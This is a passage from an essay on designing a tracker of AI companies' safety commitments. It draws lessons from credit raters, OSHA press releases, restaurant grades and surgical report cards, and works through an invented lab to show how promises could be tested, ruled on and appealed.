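A scorer who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to score it leniently. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found this kind of leniency among credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, they compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they covered, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation.

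The hope of a better job can also encourage good work. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts of mortgage securities and similar products. The two results are compatible, since an analyst can impress most employers with accuracy while favouring the one that is about to make an offer. A ban on ever joining an AI company would therefore deter some of a tracker's best applicants. A rule covering the period just before a move would be more useful.

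When Kevin Klyman left the transparency index to join Google, a colleague reviewed his contributions, which came close to what Dodd-Frank requires of rating agencies. A tracker could make this routine by having scorers immediately report any job discussions with a company and stop scoring it. A colleague would then recheck their rulings on that company from the previous year. The recheck should also cover the company's competitors, since a scorer can help a future employer by being harsh to its rivals.

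Trackers also hire from labs, because former employees are often the only outsiders who understand how a lab works. These hires may still own the lab's shares or be bound by its contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised after Vox reported the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from them. Before hiring someone from a lab, a tracker should ask to see any such agreement, because a scorer who is legally barred from criticising a company can't be trusted to rule that it kept its promises.

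## When publishing results changes conduct: workplace safety, restaurants and company ratings

Companies may ignore a tracker even if it is accurate, independent and well insured. Firms that missed their 2020 climate targets, for example, suffered almost no consequences. Publicity seems to have worked much better in workplace safety. The evidence that restaurant grades work is weaker than people long believed, and publishing death rates for heart surgery made some patients worse off.

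### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces each year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to large fines. The cut-off was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade magazines.

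OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about a fine if it was above a cut-off of about $40,000. OSHA did not announce the cut-off, so employers could not try to stay just below it, and a factory fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared cases on either side of the cut-off to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

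Johnson's 2017 draft shows where the 73% comes from. Regional offices often ignored the rule, so a fine above the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Inspectors found an average of 0.45 fewer violations at the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cut-off. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 (0.45 / 0.26) of the roughly 2.4 violations usually found per inspection.

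Johnson's checks support this interpretation. He found no effect at invented cut-offs set at other amounts, and nearby workplaces in other sectors did not improve. Before 2009, fines above $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that cut-off.

The draft's result on injuries is less convincing. There were 47% fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalisations around workplaces fined just above the cut-off than around those fined just below it. But the cut-off changed whether OSHA issued a press release in only about a quarter of cases. To produce that drop, each release would have had to prevent nearly twice as many serious accidents as the average neighbourhood had. The releases may well have prevented injuries, but probably fewer than this result implies.

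Johnson also estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. He explained the calculation to Safety+Health for *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and found about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These rounded figures give

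311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194

which is close to 210. The 2017 draft put the number at "at least 40" because it counted only workplaces within five kilometres. Both estimates leave out any effect that an inspection has on neighbouring workplaces, so they probably flatter the press release. It still seems to have been a very cheap way to improve safety.

Employers could have improved because they feared bad publicity or because the news reminded them that OSHA was active. Johnson's evidence supports the first explanation. If employers had been learning what inspectors were looking for, they should have fixed mainly the problems described in the release, but they improved at least as much on other problems. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that employers improved only where unions were strong. Workers seem to have used the news to demand safer conditions,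 and they needed bargaining power to succeed.

Customers can also react to published violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. The school also reports that, according to a former OSHA director, company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

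Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with reducing injuries across an area. Comparing workplaces on either side of the cut-off answers most of this objection, because the other influences should be similar on both sides. His better criticism is that an employer with 100 minor violations and a small fine never appeared in a press release, although it might have had worse problems than one with a single large fine. An AI tracker that publicises only dramatic breaches would likewise miss a company that breaks many small promises.

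The most useful finding for AI is that employers reacted to news about other employers. A ruling against one developer might lead its competitors to check whether they are keeping their own promises. But OSHA's releases announced a government inspector's findings and a fine, and a nonprofit's ruling comes with neither. The policy of issuing them was also easy to end, and Johnson reports that the first Trump administration ended it.

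### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display to customers. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California after the grades were introduced. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

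In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho and colleagues repeated the original analysis with more data. They extended the hospital records from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to the authorities. The longer records showed a major salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded by tightening their safety practices. Salmonella cases were therefore already falling when Los Angeles introduced grades.

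Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model estimated about the same benefit.

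The model's second problem was that it assumed food-borne illnesses and other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one fell and the other rose. Jin and Leslie used the other digestive illnesses as a comparison to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The next table shows changes in the logarithm of admissions after 1998, which are roughly proportional changes.

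| | Food-borne illness | Other digestive illness |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Rest of Southern California | −0.19 | +0.09 |

A full comparison takes the difference between the two areas for each kind of illness and subtracts one from the other:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

This is no effect. The original model in effect replaced both Southern California figures with their average, −0.05:

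(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27

That looks like a 24% fall in food poisoning, and the model's mistaken assumption produced all of it.

With only this assumption corrected, the model still shows a fall in Los Angeles, though a smaller one, when the comparison is the rest of California and the data cover only the original five years. The result disappears when the comparison also accounts for the outbreak, which barely affected Northern California.

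In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to central and Northern California, but agreed that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had started in 1994, four years before the grades, and that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles, whereas illness fell by a similar amount across the region at once. San Diego is also 120 miles from Los Angeles, which makes an effect there less plausible. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is much better, and no good evidence remains that the grades prevented food poisoning in Los Angeles.

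The grades may still have changed what restaurants did. Jin and Leslie also found that hygiene scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants with an A earned more, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine either result. Other evidence suggests that customers use hygiene scores when they see them while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

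AI trackers could easily repeat the mistake about food poisoning. Suppose a tracker had started in late 2025 and found that developers published more safety frameworks in 2026. The increase could have come entirely from SB 53, which made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in January 2026.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. Pennsylvania began publishing rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992, and New York also added rates for individual surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record, so they could improve their rates by turning down the patients most likely to die.

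*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of public report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Studying only surgery patients would hide the harm, because surgeons chose whom to operate on. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed elderly heart attack patients, who nearly always go to hospital whatever a report card shows. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states between 1987 and 1994.

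Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among bypass patients, but this apparent benefit of the report cards did not extend to all heart attack patients. Healthier heart attack patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. Sicker ones had no more operations than before, and their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Their death rate also rose, though the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

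The report cards did some good, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have improved later.

A tracker could create the same incentive by ranking AI developers on how often their models fail the developers' own safety tests. The easiest way to score well would be to choose easy tests or leave the riskiest model untested. A tracker can make this harder by starting with every major model a company has released, as Dranove and colleagues started with every heart attack patient, and recording which ones have no results. It should also show how difficult each promise is, so that a company promising strong protection against foreign spies does not look worse than one promising only a password policy.

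### Which companies respond to a bad rating

Firms seem to improve more after a bad rating when improvement is cheap. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel (2007) studied more than 650 American firms when a large rating agency began to cover companies it had not rated before. Firms with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others, especially if they could do so at low cost. The published version, *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), adds that firms might respond more if they expected greater benefits.

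The firms did not choose when the agency started rating them, which makes it less likely that they had planned the improvements anyway. But some firms probably received poor ratings after an unusually bad year and would have recovered without being rated. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* offers some reassurance, because it reports that poorly rated firms cut toxic emissions more than both unrated and well-rated firms. It also describes research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who found that rated firms cut emissions further when more of their peers were also rated. Covering a whole industry may therefore work better than covering only its most famous company.

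A study of some of the first social and environmental ratings, from the early 1990s, found, however, that favourable ratings led firms to do worse afterwards, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). An AI tracker should therefore keep checking companies that have done well, especially those it has given an award or badge.

Campaigners can also use a ranking to put pressure on a company. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression, says that investors cited its data in a shareholder resolution and that Apple made changes in response. The ranking's staff have an obvious interest in showing that it works, and other pressures on Apple may have mattered more, but investors could cite the data only because it was public. SMEX, a digital rights group, used the ranking's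 published method to assess telecoms companies in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Who could act on a ruling about an AI company?

In the successful cases, people got a clear result in time to use it, they had some power over the company, and the company could afford to improve. The table applies these conditions to the main audiences for an AI track record.

| Audience | What it can do | When it needs the ruling | What it might realistically obtain |
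|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Choose another supplier | Before signing or renewing a contract | A missing safety report on the model they use |
| Staff | Object, resign or turn down a job | Before a release or a job decision | A delayed release, or better protection for whistleblowers |
| Investors | Question executives, vote or decline to invest | Before a funding round or annual meeting | A published policy or a stronger board committee |
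| Insurers | Charge more or exclude a risk | Before the policy renews | Proof of particular security controls |
| Government buyers | Make a promise a condition of the contract | While drafting the contract | An outside audit, or access for testers |
| Legislators | Turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty | While they can still amend a bill | A reporting rule that covers every large developer |

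Staff may have the most power because AI researchers are hard to replace, even though few belong to unions. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They acted to protect their chief executive, though, and might not do the same over a skipped safety test. Employees who own shares also lose money if a ruling hurts the company.

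Government buyers are the next most promising audience, because they can write a promise into a contract and check it later. But they need a clear answer, and a two-part ruling like the one suggested for GPT-5.3-Codex may be accurate without fitting a yes-or-no box on a form. In that case, a purchasing official could ask the company to supply the missing evidence before signing the contract, which would give the company an easy way to correct the problem.

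Ordinary customers have less reason to act on a track record, since a skipped safety test rarely makes a chatbot worse at the task they bought it for. Large corporate customers have more influence and already send suppliers long questionnaires about security. Investors can press a company for a cheap improvement, as they seem to have done with Apple, but share prices barely moved when companies missed climate targets. Insurers have a direct interest in avoiding losses, but they need evidence that companies that break safety promises file more claims, and there are too few claims to show that yet.

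Legislators are slow, and a ruling on one company's promise may be out of date by the time they vote. But only they can remove a company's best excuse for breaking an expensive promise, which is that its competitors never made one. No other audience is likely to make a developer pause a flagship model for a year while its rivals continue.

### Have AI scorecards changed what developers do?

The best evidence concerns disclosure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Some of the rise reflects a different group of companies and a new procedure, in which the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves. But the companies also disclosed previously private information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators each, apparently because the researchers asked for it and scored the answers. The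 average score was lower in 2025, when many of the indicators were harder, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

The AI Safety Index provides weaker evidence that publishing results changes conduct. Five companies answered its survey in 2025, and five of nine did for the July 2026 edition. This shows that some developers care enough about their grade to spend time on it. But answering earns credit, so a company can raise its grade without changing how it tests or protects its models.

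Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause while the institute was grading them. The Index did not prevent this, though the companies might have weakened their pledges further without it. This fits the research on environmental ratings, in which firms improved most where improvement cost them least.

Publicity has changed an AI developer's conduct in at least one case, though it came from a news story rather than a tracker. After Vox reported on agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI released them from those agreements. The story was based on documents, so the facts were clear. Current staff had a direct interest in the outcome, and OpenAI gave up little by releasing the former employees. A tracker might have similar success when it exposes a missing report or an unfair contract term.

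A tracker could measure its own effect by copying the researchers who sent warning letters to state legislators. If it followed ten promises at each of 15 companies, it could send reminders about a randomly chosen half of the 150 promises, then compare how many the companies kept in each half. If companies usually keep about 60%, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be luck. A company might also shift effort from its other promises to the ones in the reminder, which would make the reminders look more effective than they were. The tracker should also check whether companies kept more promises overall than in previous years.

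## What the cases share and a design built from them

The table compares eight of the systems covered so far. The row on Gujarat describes the system before the experiment.

| Case | Who supplies the evidence | Who rules | Who can appeal | Who pays | What follows a bad entry | Best-documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies, the press, outside researchers | Seven experts | Anyone can write in, but there is no set procedure | Donors | Bad publicity | Credit for endorsing the institute's own policy |
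| Climate targets reported to CDP | Companies | Companies | Nobody | Companies, investors, donors | Almost nothing | 31% of targets disappeared |
| eBay ratings | Buyers | Buyers | Sellers can reply or report blackmail | eBay, from sellers' fees | Lower prices, fewer sales | Fear of retaliation kept buyers quiet |
| Credit reports | Lenders, debt collectors | Credit bureaus | Consumers, by law | Lenders and other users | Costlier credit, or none | Bureaus took the supplier's word in disputes |
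| PolitiFact's promise meters | Reporters | Reporters and editors | Readers can report errors | Advertisers, grants, partners, readers | Bad publicity | Trump got credit for avoiding cuts he had proposed |
| Bond ratings | Issuers | Agency analysts | Issuers | Issuers | Higher borrowing costs | Moody's downgraded 83% of its 2006 AAA mortgage securities |
| Gujarat audits | Auditors | Auditors, then the regulator | Plants, against the regulator's orders | Plants | Fines or closure | Auditors put 7% of plants over a limit that 59% exceeded |
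| OSHA press releases | Inspectors | OSHA | Employers, against the citation | Taxpayers | A fine and local news coverage | A new administration ended them |

Judges in these systems tend to make mistakes that favour whoever can reward or punish them. Bond issuers and Gujarat's plants chose who graded them and got lenient grades. eBay's sellers could not choose their buyers but could retaliate, so unhappy buyers stayed silent. Credit bureaus believe their customers, the lenders, over consumers. The people running a tracker should therefore ask how the company could reward or punish each person who works on a ruling.

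AI companies, bond issuers and firms with climate targets supply much of the evidence about themselves, so they can protect their records by disclosing less. A track record reduces that advantage by prominently showing which commitments have "no public evidence" and which have "lapsed".

The cases differ on whether to delete old entries. Credit law removes most bad entries after seven years, while SBTi's deletions made its list of climate commitments misleading. A lender predicting one person's next payment can ignore an old lapse, but someone studying whether voluntary promises work needs every case. A permanent archive with summaries of, say, the last five years serves both.

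Independence also conflicts with access. The Midas Project could criticise Google freely but could not see whether Google had tested its updated Deep Think. METR saw more of GPT-5, but OpenAI's staff had to approve its report. It therefore makes sense for assessors with access to publish what they find, and for a tracker that has signed no agreement with the company to decide what the findings mean for the company's promises. The tracker's entry should state which evidence came from assessors with access, because the company may have influenced what they published.

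Publishing all the evidence would expose some sources. The researchers who scored the White House pledges printed a quotation for every score, but quoting a leaked memo could get the employee who leaked it fired. A tracker could open inquiries based on confidential evidence but base its rulings only on documents it can publish. It would then miss some breaches that only insiders can prove, and I expect some of those to be serious.

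### One promise from publication to correction

An invented lab, Calder AI, shows how the parts of a record could fit together. On 1 March 2027 it writes on its website, "We will publish a safety report within 30 days of each major release." This is clearer than most AI commitments, but people could still argue about what counts as a safety report, which releases are major, and when a release happens.

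Vague terms lead to later disputes over whether a promise was kept. *Our new Government Tracker is live*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, lists government pledges that lacked a clear measure of success, such as raising confidence in the police. It adds that unclear definitions had contributed to accusations of broken promises after a rise in employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax.

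The tracker therefore writes its test in March, before anyone knows which side the details will help:

- A release is major if Calder gives the model a new whole version number or calls it the company's most capable model.
- The 30 days start when the first paying customer can use the model, even if Calder calls it a preview.
- A safety report is a public document about that model. It must give results from at least one test for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards in use.

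Calder has 21 days to comment. It asks for an exception for versions that only fix faults, and the tracker agrees.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Calder makes the promise | A dated copy of the page |
| 2 April | The tracker settles the test | The test, with Calder's comments |
| 1 June | Calder opens Calder 4 to business customers as a preview | A deadline of 1 July |
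| 14 June | Calder opens the model to everyone | The same deadline |
| 2 July | Two scorers check separately. One finds no report, and the other accepts a blog post from launch day | "Under review" |
| 5 July | The scorers agree that the post contains no test results. The tracker sends Calder a draft ruling and the evidence | "Under review" |
| 9 July | Calder publishes a full report | The report and its date |
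| 20 July | Calder replies that the release was on 14 June, so the report came on day 25 | "Under review" |
| 27 July | The tracker rules | "Broken: report eight days late", beside Calder's dated reply |
| 3 August | Calder appeals | "Under appeal" |
| 31 August | A separate panel upholds the ruling | The panel's vote and reasons |
| 12 October | Calder shows that the report first went online on 7 July, at another address | "Broken: report six days late", with the old wording and the reason for the change |

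The tracker keeps the scorers' first answers as well as their agreed one. If it measured agreement only after they had talked, the figure would always be close to 100%, however clear or unclear the test was.

Calder loses because the tracker had published a different rule for dating releases two months earlier and Calder had not objected. Its argument is still reasonable, since many people would date a release from the day everyone could use the model. A tracker cannot bind a company just by sending it a definition, so if Calder had ignored the letter in March, the panel would also have to decide whether a reasonable reader would count a paid preview as a release. I think most would, because customers were already using the model, but the case would be much closer.

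The tracker draws the panel's three members by lot from a standing list, leaving out anyone with recent ties to Calder or a competitor. It pays them the same fee whichever way they vote, from money it sets aside at the start of the year. Critics can appeal too, for instance by arguing that the report barely describes the safeguards and so doesn't count as a report.

A report that is six days late does far less harm than a missing one, so the entry should rate the seriousness of the breach separately from the ruling. The ruling is still "broken", because Calder itself chose the number 30. After the October correction, the tracker sends the new wording to everyone it knows used the old wording.

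None of this needs a large staff. Suppose a tracker follows ten promises at each of 15 companies, and two scorers each spend four hours a year on every promise, for a total of 1,200 hours. Fifteen appeals, each heard by three panel members who spend eight hours apiece, would add 360. The resulting 1,560 hours are roughly one person's working year. Promises about private conduct, such as who has access to model weights, would take much longer.

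### What appeals are worth

The deterrence model gives a rough estimate of how much the appeal stage helps. If companies break 20 of 100 promises, the careful tracker correctly flags 12 of the broken promises and wrongly flags 8 kept ones, so 60% of its flags are right. If companies' appeals then remove 80% of the false flags and, because panels also make mistakes, 10% of the true ones, 10.8 true flags and 1.6 false ones remain, and about 87% are right.

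The table adds two variations. In one, companies' lawyers get a quarter of the true flags removed. In the other, the panel makes only its original mistakes, and critics' appeals uncover two of the breaches the tracker missed. A recorded breach costs the company $200m throughout.

| | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
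| No appeals | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.10 | $100m |
| Companies appeal | 10.8 | 1.6 | 87% | 0.54 | 0.02 | $104m |
| Companies appeal, with very persuasive lawyers | 9 | 1.6 | 85% | 0.45 | 0.02 | $86m |
| Companies and critics appeal | 12.8 | 1.6 | 89% | 0.64 | 0.02 | $124m |

Companies' appeals make the record much more trustworthy but add only $4m to the deterrent, because they also remove true flags, which nearly cancels out the benefit. With these numbers, appeals weaken the deterrent if panels overturn more than about 13% of true flags. Readers would hardly notice, because the share of correct flags is almost the same with ordinary lawyers as with very persuasive ones, so a tracker could report high accuracy while losing its deterrent effect.

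Critics' appeals deter breaches more than companies' appeals do here, although the assumption that they uncover a quarter of the missed breaches is generous. The $104m may also understate the effect of companies' appeals, because a recorded breach would probably cost more than $200m once customers trusted the record more.

### The penalty on ambitious promises

A lab that makes ten difficult promises will probably break some, so a record that affects sales gives every lab a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. This is the main objection to tracking commitments, and making the record more accurate only partly answers it.

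The Open Government Partnership is an international organisation whose member governments commit to reforms in transparency and public participation. It deals with part of the problem by rating a promise before anyone knows whether the government will keep it. Its Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) reviews each country's plan at the start and again at the end. The table lists the questions in the *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025).

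| Stage | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Can a reviewer verify the commitment as written? | Yes or no |
| Start | Does it concern transparency, participation or accountability? | Yes or no |
| Start | How much could it change? | Unclear, modest, substantial |
| End | How much of it did the government complete? | No evidence available, not started, limited, substantial, complete |
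| End | What did it achieve? | No notable results, moderate results, significant results |

The IRM does not assess a commitment further if nobody could verify it. It rates the potential of promises to continue what the government already does as "unclear". The same category would be useful for tracking AI companies' commitments, since such promises can inflate a record, as they did slightly with election pledges.

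To see what separate ratings would change, compare Calder with an invented competitor, Dunmore.

| | Calder | Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 10 | 6 |
| Untestable | 0 | 3 |
| Kept, existing practice | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Kept, modest change | 3 of 4 | None made |
| Kept, substantial change | 2 of 4 | None made |
| Share of testable promises kept | 70% | 100% |

The full table shows that Calder kept five promises that required it to change something, while Dunmore made no such promises. The bottom row alone makes Dunmore look more reliable. Separate ratings make the comparison fairer, but a company that makes ambitious promises still risks bad publicity, since Calder has three breaches that a journalist can put in a headline and Dunmore has none.

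Someone also has to judge how ambitious each promise is, which is harder than judging whether it is testable. *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction* (2019) ranks pledges from 22 Australian election manifestos by specificity. "We will put our country first" ranks near the bottom, and a promise to create 2,000 jobs in Adelaide ranks much higher. But a promise to retain the existing health insurance system, which would change nothing, ranks above a promise to build a stronger economy because it is more specific. A tracker that used specificity to measure ambition would therefore give labs credit for detailed promises to continue what they already do.

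The IRM's ratings have not stopped governments from making weak promises. One advocate complained in *OGP IRM United States Action Plan Review 2022–2024 posted for public comment* that the American plan was full of vague commitments, most of which already existed. The post is by a critic of the government and covers only one country. It also quotes the IRM's advice to choose the most promising commitments and make them more specific and measurable. The government received that advice while it could still act on it, which is an advantage of rating promises early.

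The Partnership has also tried rewarding ambition directly. Under an older rule, set out in a report template (Open Government Partnership, 2019), a commitment could earn a star only if its design was verifiable, relevant and potentially transformative, and if the government had carried it out well enough. A similar star would give AI companies a reason to make hard promises, and they could not earn one by carrying on as before.

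Accurate rulings also make it less costly for labs to make promises. In the deterrence model, a lab that keeps every promise still loses f × L on average for each one the tracker judges, a loss it could avoid by staying silent. Companies' appeals reduce that loss from $20m to $4m per promise, though they hardly change the deterrent.

The tracker can also discourage labs from staying silent by asking them all the same questions. If Calder has promised a report within 30 days, the tracker asks Dunmore whether it will do the same and publishes "declined" or "no answer" next to Calder's entry. Choosing the questions gives the tracker some power to push its own policies, which was the problem with the AI Safety Index's question about superintelligence. The tracker could limit that power by asking only about promises that at least two labs have already made.

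For the most burdensome promises, AI Lab Watch suggests a commitment that depends on competitors. A lab would promise to take a step if it gets assurance that all the other frontier labs will take it too, and would explain what counts as assurance. The lab would not have to fall behind its competitors to keep its word. The explanation is essential because without it the lab could wait forever. Until the lab gets that assurance, the tracker should mark the promise "not triggered" rather than "kept".

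### How the IRM reviews its own reports

The IRM has a more developed system for comments than any of the AI trackers described earlier. A researcher drafts the report under staff supervision, and an outside expert reviews it. The government and other national participants then have 21 days to comment before publication, and the IRM tells the government's representative how it dealt with the comments. After that, anyone can comment for 14 days. The IRM publishes those comments with the final report unless a commenter asks it not to.

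If evidence is missing, the researcher first looks in the country's online repository and then tries at least twice to reach the responsible official, using at least two means of contact. If that fails, the report records the gap and the attempts. A tracker could follow the same rule before entering "no public evidence". This would prevent false alarms in which a company has the document but nobody asked for it.

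Researchers, reviewers and members of the panel that oversees the IRM declare their conflicts of interest every year, and anyone with an actual conflict is dismissed or is ineligible for a contract. But the IRM is part of the Partnership's support unit, whose staff may comment on drafts. The manual lets the IRM make the final decisions on its reports and describes no separate appeal panel. A government that disagrees with a finding can comment, and the people who wrote the finding decide whether to change it. I would add a separate appeal panel for AI companies, which have more money at stake and more lawyers.

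The IRM is also slow by the standards of the AI industry. The Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Results Report* (2021) puts publication at four months after a plan ends. A lab could release another model in that time, and customers would have chosen the old one without knowing about the breach. Calder's draft ruling took four days, and the public could see from 2 July that a review was under way.

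### How much of the work AI can do

*Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving nearly all of this work to AI, an idea it calls "reliability tracking". Software would collect a person's or organisation's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would score each one, and a browser add-on would display the ratings, with a warning about unreliable speakers. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

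Some of the details would suit a tracker of AI companies. Forethought suggests counting who deletes old statements, which is close to recording lapsed commitments. Its suggestion to use a weighted average across plausible interpretations of vague claims is worse. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that might produce a result like "two-thirds broken", which matches neither side's reading and doesn't show OpenAI what evidence would improve the result. To address the risk of lawsuits, Forethought suggests making clear that the tracker only reports what its method produced. That may not help much, since the tracker would still be publishing the accusation.

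Forethought acknowledges that accuracy would be a problem but expects developers to make the errors small enough. Published tests have had mixed results. *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes PromiseEval, a competition in which teams built software to analyse companies' environmental and social reports. The winning English entry scored 0.76 out of 1 at recognising promises and 0.53 at working out when someone could verify them. Its overall score of 0.678 barely beat the organisers' baseline of 0.677.

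PromiseEval tests whether software understands what a company wrote, not whether the company later kept its word. It also contains very few misleading passages, which are the cases that matter most. Annotators gave that label to only 10 of the 549 English passages that offered evidence for a promise. Software that never used the label would miss all 10 and still be wrong on less than 2% of the passages.

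Newer models do not clearly do better on this kind of text. *ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, 2026) combined English PromiseEval questions with other tests of how well models interpret corporate commitments. GPT-5.1 got 67.7% right, and a much smaller model trained for the purpose got 73.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 45.5% on checking claims against evidence.

Some of these errors depend on what one counts as a promise. In one example, the answer key labeled a company's description of how it trains staff for dangerous work as a commitment, but GPT-5.1 and three other large models did not. The models' answer would be right for an AI tracker, because the passage does not say that the company will do anything. In a more worrying example, a company quotes a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming, and every model that Lee and Kim compared on this passage treated it as the company's own commitment.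 A tracker with this error would record companies as breaking promises they never made.

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a tracker's real job. Human annotators used later filings to judge 1,000 claims about the future from documents that 50 companies filed before selling shares to the public. Models judged the same claims and matched the human rulings between 18% and 44% of the time. The annotators had marked 37% of the claims "delivered", so a program that always answered "delivered" would have beaten some of the models and come close to the best.

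The models were especially poor at finding failures. People ruled that companies had not delivered on 31 claims and had reversed another 7. GPT-6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, gave either ruling to only 4 claims, so it caught at most 4 of the 38 failures, or about 11%. Kannan and colleagues did not test today's strongest models, which would probably do better. Each model also saw at most eight passages per claim, so some mistakes may come from the search rather than the model's judgement.

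Their rules for rulings would work well for AI promises. Missing evidence does not count as failure, a claim cannot fail before its deadline, and "reversed" requires explicit evidence that the company abandoned or contradicted the claim. The software also checks that every quotation a model gives appears in its source. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the ruling.

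Models are much better at applying a written rule to a text they are given. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models repeat yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, and did the same tasks themselves. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Models and humans also disagreed among themselves on the same texts, and a clearer rule increased agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with experts' coding of interview transcripts 87% to 93% of the time.

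These results are compatible with the poor ones. In the successful studies, someone had already chosen the texts and written the rules, while judging a company's follow-through means combining evidence from several documents and years. This suggests that a tracker could use models as extra readers once people have decided on the test and assembled the evidence. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers, which would also help a tracker find badly worded tests before they cause a dispute.

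A model can also give the right answer without following the rule. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) changes the coding rules as one way to check for this, and recommends human review whenever a model fails such a check. A tracker could run the same check on Calder's case by changing "30 days" to "45 days" in the test. Calder's report would then be on time, so a model that still answered "broken" would not be following the rule.

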